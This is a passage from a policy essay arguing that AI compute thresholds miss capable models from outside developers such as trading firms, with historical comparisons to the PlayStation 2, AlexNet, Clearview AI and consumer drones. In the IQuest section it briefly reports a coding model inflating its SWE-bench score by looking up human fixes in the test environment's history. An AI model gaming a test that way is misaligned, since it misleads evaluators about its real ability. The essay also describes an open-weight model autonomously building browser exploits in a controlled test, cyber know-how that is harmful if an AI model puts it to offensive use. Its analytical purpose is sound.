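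"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on that post thought the largest Claude models had probably crossed the threshold. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

Even so, California's definition of a frontier model would cover Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and leave out Claude models that advanced the frontier a year or more later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data set above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leaving out those Claude models makes little practical difference for Anthropic, which is on every list of frontier labs and is still a frontier developer in California if even one of its models exceeds the threshold.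 But an outside developer that matched those Claude models with the same compute would not be a frontier developer under California's rules.

### Post-training, distillation and time to think

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model from scratch. A developer can also add capabilities after pretraining, using a small fraction of the original compute.

Heim and Koessler cite research from 2023 that found post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, post-training usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because counting every later adjustment would be laborious and would barely change the total.

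Post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities while barely changing its total training compute. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, and post-training that uses little compute makes it perform like a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its official count will stay close to 4 × 10²⁴. Europe and California include post-training in their totals. This helps with labs that now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but hardly helps with a small firm whose improvements take little compute.

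Newer evidence comes from the frontier labs themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold back from crossing each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Some of the figures appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

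| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 model had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 clearly had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

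Heim and Koessler link compute to ability through loss, but in these models loss was a poor guide to ability. They had foreseen that pretraining might come to matter less. They expected any such change to be gradual, but o1 appeared only months after their paper.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another way to improve a model with little compute. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that found good answers, so the weaker model only has to learn from the results. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens of such answers takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a two-thousandth of Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

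The weaker model learns mainly what the collected answers cover, and distillation alone seldom makes it better than its teacher. An outside developer is therefore more likely to use distillation to catch up with a frontier lab than to get ahead of one. But if the frontier lab's model has a dangerous capability, catching up may be enough to do harm.

A model can also become more capable without further training if its operator lets it reason longer about each question, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Generating a million tokens with a model of 40 billion active parameters takes about 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A hundred attempts of that length take 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeated attempts help most where someone can easily check the answer, which makes them particularly relevant to hacking, where an attack either works or fails.

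In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation per answer. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but extra computation per answer can reduce the training an ability requires, and the European threshold doesn't count the computation used to run a model. Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful for screening.

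Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that when capability came mainly from huge pretraining runs, regulators could follow the few companies able to afford one. If capability also comes from other sources, more companies will produce frontier models, and regulators will need more than a general sense of which ones matter. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be running out of good data. That now looks too pessimistic, since 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors. Developers now seem able to improve models through both pretraining and the newer methods.

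Some developers may also keep a model under a threshold on purpose, but the line would lose its grip even if nobody tried.

### How many models are above the lines?

The most detailed public list of large models is Epoch AI's, which runs to about the middle of 2025. It has 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, plus another 22 that Epoch AI thought probably used less but couldn't rule out. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI marked the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

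Most of the names are familiar, but one entry is Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with low precision. Metabrain was therefore probably large enough to fall under Europe's heaviest duties if Aramco put it on the market there.

Epoch AI found these models by reviewing companies known to have enough hardware and by searching leaderboards, popular downloads and recent releases. It also looked for models of this size in audio, biology and game-playing and found none. This is decent evidence that no company had announced one by then, but the search would have missed a large model that a firm trained for its own traders and never submitted to a benchmark.

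Forecasters expected the number of models above the compute thresholds to grow quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The 10²⁶ forecasts may be too high, because McCandlish's statement suggests that a leading lab made much of its progress in 2026 with smaller training runs than the trend implied.

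Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions together. That makes sense for tracking big training runs, but it doesn't separately count the post-trained versions, which are the models an outside developer is most likely to make.

To keep up with algorithmic progress, a regulator has to lower the compute threshold, which then covers many more developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and most of them posed no threat. Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for the efficiency of the training method. It would track ability better, but a regulator would need to know how the developer trained the model, and raw compute is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

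### Starting from someone else's model

An outside developer can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and post-training it on the work its own product does. A company that sells coding tools, for instance, can give the model thousands of programming tasks, run automatic tests on the results, and use reinforcement learning to favour the solutions that pass. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, started from open weights for its model SWE-2.1. A developer that does this gets a general model that somebody else paid for and spends its own money on the part its customers notice.

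According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of pretraining compute, so the product company will usually stay below the thresholds however capable its model is. This is often harmless, but a model that gets better at finding and fixing software faults will often get better at finding faults to exploit, whether or not its developer wanted that.

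How capable such a model can be depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that, on 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Narrower tests of dangerous skills may be the better guide, because a developer can do well on general benchmarks without matching the frontier in hacking. Both comparisons exclude the stronger models that labs haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than these figures suggest.

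Even with a gap of this size, anyone can still obtain a model with a lot of ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, worked on its own to build functioning attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A company that adopted this model for ordinary programming would also acquire that ability.

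### Does the frontier still get there first?

Defenders of the present arrangement can accept nearly all of this and reply that the timing supports their case. If cheap models repeat what expensive ones did some months earlier, a frontier lab will develop each dangerous capability before any outside developer does. Its evaluators will find the capability, and governments, software companies and hospitals can use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare. On this view, a threshold only needs to catch the first developer to reach a capability.

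This reply is mostly right for general-purpose models, and it is a good reason to keep watching the frontier labs most closely. It also means that some of the more alarming scenarios are less likely. For example, a game studio that post-trains an open-weight model will probably not produce an ability that no frontier lab has seen.

However, the warning is short. In three to seven months, a browser maker can fix known flaws and get the fixes to most users, but that is too little time for a hospital to replace old equipment or a legislature to pass a law. The warning also depends on the frontier lab testing for the right thing and telling the people who need to act. By McCandlish's figures, some of the first models to reach a dangerous capability may now fall below the American compute threshold themselves. In that case, the warning would come from voluntary testing and company policy rather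 than from the threshold.

The reply also assumes that models trained with less compute develop the same capabilities as frontier models, only later. That is a fair assumption for a model distilled from a frontier model or post-trained for a familiar task. It is less convincing for a model trained on data that no frontier lab has, such as a company's years of private laboratory results or trading records, because that model might learn something that general models never do.

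## Have important capabilities come from unexpected industries before?

Officials who oversaw earlier technologies also had to decide which industries to watch, and they sometimes chose the wrong ones. This section compares four cases: a games console that Japan placed under export controls as possible military equipment, the game graphics chips that became the basis of modern AI, a start-up that sold face search after larger companies had chosen not to release it, and consumer drones that militants and armies turned into weapons.

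### The PlayStation 2

At the end of the 1990s, governments restricted exports of fast computers because buyers might use them to design nuclear weapons or run military systems. The United States set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials used this measure of speed as a proxy for danger, much as training compute, which measures total operations, is used for AI models.

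In June 1999, the American limit for computer sales to countries such as China was 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). The Commerce Department decided that Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 was too powerful to ship there without notifying the US government. Sanger (1999) pointed out in *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* that a Chinese officer could still get one from a toy shop in Hong Kong.

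Japan imposed export controls on the PlayStation 2 in March 2000, the month it went on sale. Chang (2000) reported in *Sony* that the trade ministry had classed the console as a general-purpose product related to conventional weapons because some of its components could be used in devices such as missile guidance systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* attributed the concern to the console's ability to process high-quality images quickly. The ministry had recent reasons for concern, as Japanese civilian radar had been found in a North Korean submarine sunk in 1998, and police had arrested two Japanese men in January 2000 on suspicion of shipping rocket-launcher parts to Iran.

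Exports worth more than 50,000 yen needed a licence. A console cost 39,800 yen, so anyone who took two out of the country without permission risked up to five years in prison. Sony already had permission to export to Europe and the United States, and it described the controls as little more than extra paperwork. Hong (2000) gives a slightly different history, in which the ministry first acted because of the console's encryption and added the concern about weapons in April. By 18 April the ministry was already simplifying the procedure.

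The story came back in December, when an American news site cited a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report that as many as 4,000 PlayStation 2s had gone to Iraq, where the military might link them into a supercomputer. Huffman (2000), in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*, found specialists unconvinced. One said the console couldn't be linked that way as sold, and another said Iraq's old missiles would be inaccurate whatever computer controlled them. According to Dunne (2000), in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations*, federal investigators learned that the suspected buyers couldn't find any PlayStation 2s and had bought 1,400 original PlayStations instead. The investigators couldn't confirm that even those had reached Iraq.

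The PlayStation 2 scare looks like a false alarm. None of these accounts identifies a console that ended up in a weapon. In *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000), an American export official said that ordinary desktop computers were more efficient and easier to get. But the idea had some technical basis, since by 2003 an American supercomputing centre had built a working cluster out of PlayStation 2s. There was also a loophole in United Nations sanctions on Iraq, which banned computer hardware but not games consoles, as the legal news service Out-Law noted.

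The American limit covered a toy because it had not changed while ordinary electronics improved. The government raised it to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, and then to 85,000 before President Clinton left office in January 2001, according to The Register (2001). In 2006 the government replaced the measure with a different formula. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, also described a weakness that changing the number could not fix, which is that a country needs data from real tests, as well as a fast computer, to simulate a nuclear explosion.

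The MTOPS limit became less useful as computers improved because it covered more and more harmless machines. A fixed training-compute threshold can fail in the same way, and it can also miss capable models.

### Graphics chips and AlexNet

To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer must do the same simple calculations for a huge number of points at once. Gamers paid for chips that did this well. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel, so the same hardware suited it. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts how Nvidia made its graphics chips easier to program for other purposes, notably with a system called CUDA in 2007.

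In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition neural network called AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. He worked with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and within a few years nearly all leading computer vision research used neural networks.

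AlexNet took very little computation by present standards. Each card could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second, and training took up to six days, or about 5.2 × 10⁵ seconds. That gives an upper limit of

2 × (1.6 × 10¹²) × (5.2 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or roughly a sixty-millionth of California's threshold. The comparison says nothing about danger, since AlexNet could only label pictures, but it does show that a small experiment can change the direction of a field.

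Governments already regulated graphics hardware before AlexNet. In December 2000 the countries that coordinate export controls on military and dual-use goods agreed to revise their rules for graphics accelerators, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001) put the changes into American law. But these controls addressed the military uses of electronics, and no authority had a reason to supervise students working on image classification. The United States first placed broad restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, ten years after AlexNet. It is hard to say whether the feared harm occurred, because hardly anyone had a harm in mind in 2012.

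The military did openly adopt game hardware in the meantime. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster from 1,716 PlayStation 3 consoles and some conventional equipment. It cost about $2 million, compared with $50 million to $80 million for the cheapest comparable machines (Graham, 2010, *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*). Its uses included analysing images from spy planes (Government Technology, *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities*). Japan's trade ministry had therefore been right that consoles could do military image processing, but wrong about how soon this would happen and who would do it.

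### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A user uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the software finds other pictures of that person online, with links that often reveal their name. The company built it by copying billions of photographs from websites, including Facebook and LinkedIn, without permission.

Google had built something similar years earlier. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had decided not to release it, and told a university audience that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of them were online (Star Tribune). He also predicted that some other company "is going to cross that line" (Newser's *Google* (2011)). Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* doubted that Google's restraint was as principled as he made it sound,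 but Google did keep the product off the market. Facebook's engineers had strapped a phone to a baseball cap and made it call out the name of whoever the wearer looked at, and Facebook did not release that either.

Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who brought Clearview to public attention, told Fresh Air in *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that experts had at first assumed the start-up had made a technical breakthrough. She concluded that it had mostly been willing to do what others weren't, which she calls "ethical arbitrage". The photographs were available to copy, and researchers had published good face-recognition software that anyone could adapt.

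Privacy regulators at the time were mostly occupied with the largest technology companies. In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, while police departments were quietly signing up for Clearview. Hill learned of Clearview that autumn from a researcher who had obtained documents from the Atlanta police through a public-records request. By the time she published her article in January 2020, more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had begun using the service, according to company figures cited by Hornyak.

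Some of the feared harm happened. Clearview's software matched Randall Reed's face to that of a suspect in thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Police in Atlanta arrested him, and he spent a week in jail. The software has also helped to catch criminals. An investigator used it to trace a man in Las Vegas who appeared in the background of a stranger's Instagram picture, and the man was then arrested for child abuse.

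The response was slow and patchy. Facebook, Google and others sent letters demanding that Clearview stop, but by Hill's account in 2023 none had sued. That October, she said that no federal law covered what Clearview had done (Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023)). The most effective American constraint was a 2008 Illinois law that forbids companies to collect people's face data without consent. It led to a 2022 settlement that stopped Clearview from selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. Illinois legislators had never heard of Clearview when they passed the law, but it still applied because it regulated an activity rather than a list of firms.

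### Consumer drones

The modern consumer drone came from the hobby and photography business. The Chinese company DJI began selling its Phantom, a small four-rotor drone, in 2013. Aviation authorities worried mainly about collisions with aircraft, and in December 2015 the United States began requiring owners to register their drones. Arms-control officials focused on much larger drones. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, the strictest controls apply to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A hobby drone can carry perhaps a kilogram for a few kilometres.

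Islamic State was using small drones to film its targets in Syria by 2014. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq picked up one of its drones, which exploded and killed two of them. A few months later, the group was regularly dropping grenade-sized bombs on Iraqi troops in Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, called commercial drones the most daunting problem his forces faced in 2016, because the troops' only defence was to fire rifles and other small arms at them.

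DJI reacted in early 2017 with a software block on flights over much of Iraq and Syria, which determined users could get around. In October 2018, Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security the power to disable threatening drones. China, where most consumer drones are made, didn't tighten its export controls on them until 2023. By then both sides in Ukraine were attaching explosives to cheap racing drones and flying them into vehicles and soldiers. The harm was far greater than the early fears of terrorism suggested, though many of the drones in that war now come from workshops that build them as weapons from commercial parts.

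### How closely these cases match a dangerous model

The graphics chips fit a pattern in which one industry makes a component and another finds a use for it that the maker hadn't planned. The Japanese government feared that the PlayStation 2 would be repurposed in the same way. This pattern only loosely resembles a company training a dangerous model, because Nvidia's customers did the AI research and scrutinising game studios would not have turned up AlexNet. It more closely resembles the supply of open-weight models and training software, where a developer in one field publishes something that makes an unexpected project in another field affordable.

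Drones are a civilian product that people repurposed, much like an open-weight model that someone downloads and adapts for an attack. They are mainly a warning about users and less about developers, since DJI never set out to make a weapon and gained no military ability of its own. The drug-discovery company that used its own software to find toxic molecules is a closer match, because the developer did the repurposing itself. The drone case is still relevant to thresholds, because it shows that controls written for large systems can leave out small ones that are cheap enough to use in great numbers.

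Clearview is the best match of the four. It was a small company outside the group that everyone was watching, and it built its AI system from publicly available materials and sold it discreetly to customers who had their own reasons to keep quiet. Its large competitors' restraint did not stop it. A frontier lab that withholds a model today is in much the same position as Google in 2011, because it can't stop an outside developer from building and selling something similar. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund, shows that such a developer can also come from finance.

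Clearview is still an imperfect precedent. Face search was a narrow ability that a small team could afford to build, whereas a model that rivals frontier models at many tasks usually costs far more. Clearview's harms have also fallen on one person at a time, which left time for lawsuits and new laws. An attack with a biological weapon might harm many people before courts or lawmakers could act.

Clearview also complicates the argument that frontier labs will reach dangerous capabilities first and so give everyone else a warning, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Google reached this capability first, and its chairman said publicly what was likely to happen next. Governments then had more than eight years before Hill's article, but Congress passed no law on the matter.

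### Why the cases give no rate

People remember Clearview, AlexNet and weaponised drones because they had real consequences, and the PlayStation 2 because the fear about it now seems comical. People rarely discuss the thousands of products that moved from one industry to another and did no harm, so these four cases are not good evidence that surprises usually turn out badly.

Estimating how often important capabilities from unexpected industries prove harmful requires dividing the number of harmful cases by the number of all such cases. Historical records give a partial count of the harmful cases and almost no information about the total. Three famous harmful cases could be three out of ten, which would be alarming, or three out of ten thousand, which would be much less so.

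Selection also partly explains the long delays in these cases. If a regulator stops a problem early, there is usually no disaster to write about. But some surprises may be missing because nobody has discovered them. Clearview might have stayed hidden for longer if one researcher hadn't asked the Atlanta police for documents.

A single counterexample can still refute a claim that something never happens, so Clearview and the drones are enough to establish that a harmful capability can come from outside the group that officials are watching. They don't show how often this happens, and neither involved a general-purpose AI model. The PlayStation 2 is equally weak evidence that most alarms are false, because it was only one false alarm, and it did Sony little harm.

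A better test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as an old export-control list, which records what officials feared at the time. A historian could take every civilian product on one year's list and count how many later turned up in weapons. That would show how often officials' fears came true, though it would leave out dangers that no official had thought to list.

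## What could a trading firm build?

DeepSeek, whose general-purpose models rival those of the frontier labs, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that uses computer models to decide its trades. Several American and European trading firms now have more computing power than DeepSeek used for the models that made it famous.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought graphics chips so the fund could train models to predict share prices. The fund's engineers later described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang took 10,000 Nvidia chips with him when he turned to AI research, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. He spun off the AI team as DeepSeek in May 2023, and it released its first open general language model that November, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025).

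DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (Liu, 2025). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In DeepSeek's tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 is V3 trained further with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, though it trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions.

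DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing power that Europe sets as its threshold for systemic risk, and a thirtieth of California's threshold. That was less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for just under two months and estimated that renting them would cost about $5.6 million, not counting its earlier experiments.

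So a compute threshold would have missed DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was easy to notice, because it published its models' weights and described how it had trained them. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, so DeepSeek was following the frontier labs closely. The case shows that a trading firm can supply the money, chips and staff for a general-purpose model. But DeepSeek had set out to build general AI, so it isn't evidence that research on prices tends to produce such a model by accident.

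High-Flyer could easily fund DeepSeek. It managed more than 70 billion yuan (roughly $10 billion) and returned nearly 57% in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). High-Flyer still owned DeepSeek when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek wasn't short of cash but was seeking investment from Tencent and Alibaba because it needed to persuade its researchers to stay.

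This may have happened in China because venture investors there, whom Caixin Global describes as wary of expensive, uncertain AI projects, left room for quantitative funds (funds that trade using mathematical models). American investors were willing to finance OpenAI and Anthropic directly, so an American with Liang's ambitions could have raised the money without owning a hedge fund.

### Is Ubiquant a second case?

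Ubiquant is another Chinese quantitative fund that Caixin Global lists as paying for expensive pretraining. In February 2025 its researchers co-authored a paper that reported reproducing R1. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr has since linked Ubiquant's founders to the institute IQuest Research, which released a family of coding models at the start of 2026 and a larger general model in September. Ubiquant's connection to IQuest seems looser than High-Flyer's to DeepSeek because it is through the fund's founders.

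The coding models range from 7 billion to 40 billion parameters. IQuest announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software, and later corrected it to 76.2% (*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, 2026). The test environment had contained the software's later history, so the model could look up how human programmers had fixed each fault (aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*). Epoch AI deletes this history to prevent such lookups (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*). The technical report also describes using frontier models to generate training data, so the coding models owe part of their ability to distillation.

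The September model is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, pre-trained on 29 trillion tokens. Pre-training took about 6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3 took.

IQuest-Q1 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing real security flaws in large programs, compared with 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a three-day trial, security experts using IQuest-Q1 produced 30 reports of flaws, and other experts confirmed all 30. IQuest developed this ability deliberately, by training a separate expert model partly for cybersecurity and distilling it into the final one. The paper presents this as defensive work. Its list of limitations includes wrong explanations and repeated failed attempts, but not misuse.

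IQuest also uses the model to help develop its successors. In one case, an agent built on IQuest-Q1 traced a run of errors through 6,054 tool calls, found that the training data relied too heavily on a single format, and prepared a corrected training run of 2.35 billion tokens. People reviewed the diagnosis and approved the run. 新智元's *刚刚，320B中国开源黑马杀出！模型自己抓Bug，凶手是一个空格* (2026) describes another case, in which reinforcement learning had stalled without any error message. The model found that a stray space was splitting conversations, so it was learning only from the last turn of each. The average score rose from 0.704 to 0.769 after the fix, and later to 0.799.

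Ubiquant is therefore a second case if the founders' role is enough to count it. Cyberattacks and automated AI research are two of the three threats that frontier labs' safety policies mention most often, and a developer with roots in trading was working on both with a quarter of the compute specified in Europe's threshold. Its model, IQuest-Q1, was still behind the frontier. It scored 22.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on long command-line tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 53.9, and Anthropic had released a newer model by then.

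### The computing power of trading firms

The largest trading firms outside China have been buying computing power at a pace few companies outside the technology industry can match. They are mostly market-makers and proprietary traders, which trade with their own money.

| Firm | Chips | Data centres | Cloud contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | Tens of thousands, with hundreds of thousands expected soon | One in Texas, and a 15-year lease on another in Oklahoma | CoreWeave, $6 billion; Crusoe, about $13 billion over five years |
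| XTX Markets | More than 25,000 | First of five planned buildings in Kajaani, Finland, open by late November 2026 | None reported |
| Hudson River Trading | Number undisclosed; "larger than most national labs" | One inside a Norwegian mountain | CoreWeave, several billion dollars over several years; also Lambda, Google and Amazon |

Most of the figures on chips and contracts come from McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, and Jane Street's forecast comes from 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*. In June, Jane Street was also looking for another 100 to 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Its deal with Crusoe covers both training and running AI models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). The deal averages $2.6 billion a year. Heim and Koessler's optimistic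 estimate for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run was $70 million, so a year of the contract would pay for about 37 such runs at that price.

XTX Markets (2025) planned 22.5 megawatts of computing in the first Finnish building and more than €1 billion of investment across the site. Hudson River Trading is spending $1 billion on AI, according to Butcher's *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds*. Its latest contract includes Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, which CoreWeave has so far supplied to few customers (Crowdfund Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure*). Not every large fund has done the same. Citadel apparently relied on Google's data centres, and several multistrategy hedge funds wouldn't discuss theirs (Butcher, 2026, *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise*).

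XTX's stated chip count allows a rough estimate of what such a cluster could train. The firm doesn't say which chips it has. Suppose that each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision, and that a training run achieves 40% of it. In one day, 25,000 chips would do

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The cluster would reach V3's total in about four days, Europe's 10²⁵ threshold in 12 days and the American 10²⁶ threshold in about 116.

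These times depend heavily on the assumed chip. With older A100s, which are about a third as fast, the run to 10²⁶ would take just over a year. The 40% figure is also slightly high, since DeepSeek's chips averaged about a third of 10¹⁵ operations a second during V3's pretraining. To achieve these times, XTX would have to connect all its chips for a single job and stop using them for anything else. If Jane Street had 100,000 chips of the assumed type, it could reach 10²⁶ in 29 days.

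### Why a large cluster doesn't make a general model

Trading firms have plenty of training data, but it consists mainly of records of orders, trades and quotes. If each record takes 50 bytes, one petabyte holds 20 trillion of them, more than the number of tokens in V3's training text. A model could predict all of them perfectly without learning any virology or how to write a program. DatacenterDynamics describes XTX's models as producing price forecasts for financial instruments, and XTX Markets' *HR & Facilities Manager* page describes moving from statistical models to modern deep learning over ten years.

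The firms do use some other data. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* lists earnings reports among it, and McMurray mentions satellite images and writes that trading firms train their own large language models. It is unclear how literally to take that term, because a firm can use the transformer, the design behind chatbots, to predict the next trade instead of the next word, and people in the industry may well call the result a language model. A model trained only on trades would have no general abilities to worry about, however large it was, but one also trained on text and code might have many.

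The purpose of these models also limits their size. Ron Minsky, Jane Street's co-head of technology, said the aim is to estimate a fair value for whatever the firm trades. Some of the firm's fastest strategies must respond within 100 nanoseconds, and an advanced language model is perhaps a million times slower, according to Blockworks. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading said his job is to find the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed. A chatbot can still be useful if it thinks for ten minutes, but a prediction about the next minute's price is worthless if it arrives ten minutes late.

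Profit gives the firms another reason to keep training models to predict prices. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost $6.95 billion. Training a general model would tie up chips that a trading firm could be using to improve its trades, and it can rent a frontier lab's model for ordinary office work.

Staff are a weaker obstacle, because a trading firm that wanted a general model could hire people who had built one. Trading firms hire people to predict prices, so few of their current staff will have experience of turning a pretrained model into a capable agent. But they pay new machine-learning PhDs $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. Former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, and researchers have also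 moved the other way, from Two Sigma to Anthropic and from Hudson River Trading to OpenAI.

### What could change a firm's direction

The simplest change would be an owner deciding to do it. Liang didn't need to persuade outside shareholders that DeepSeek was a good use of High-Flyer's money, and many large trading firms are also privately held. Some already pay for research with no immediate use in trading. The Paris fund CFM has a machine-learning laboratory that is under no pressure to find trades. Caixin Global reports that Beijing's Renaissance Era has worked with research institutes on biomedical AI, and that this work included a genetic hypothesis generated by a model.

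Making longer-term predictions could also lead firms to build general models. Minsky called trading "AGI complete", meaning that price predictions could benefit from progress on every unsolved problem in artificial general intelligence. Though this reflects a researcher's enthusiasm rather than a business plan, it has some merit. Order records may be enough to predict prices a minute ahead, but predicting a drug company's value in a year requires judging its trials, and a model that could do this well would know a good deal of biology.

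Automating the firm's own research is a more likely and cheaper route. Trading firms employ many programmers and guard their code closely, so they have good reason not to send it to another company's model. They could post-train an open-weight model in-house. Training a model of IQuest-Q1's size on 100 billion tokens of private code and experiments would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹, or 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the XTX-sized cluster above could do in about fifteen minutes. Reinforcement learning would take longer, but total compute would still be far below any compute threshold.

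A trading firm could build an agent that designs, runs and debugs machine-learning experiments. This would be automated AI research even if every experiment were about share prices. The agent might also be good at finding security flaws. DeepSeek and IQuest published their models, but a trading firm would gain nothing by telling its rivals about such an agent, so the lack of any public example is weak evidence that nobody has one.

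### Dangers that come from trading itself

Trading algorithms can also do harm through the markets, and for this they need neither general abilities nor much computing power.

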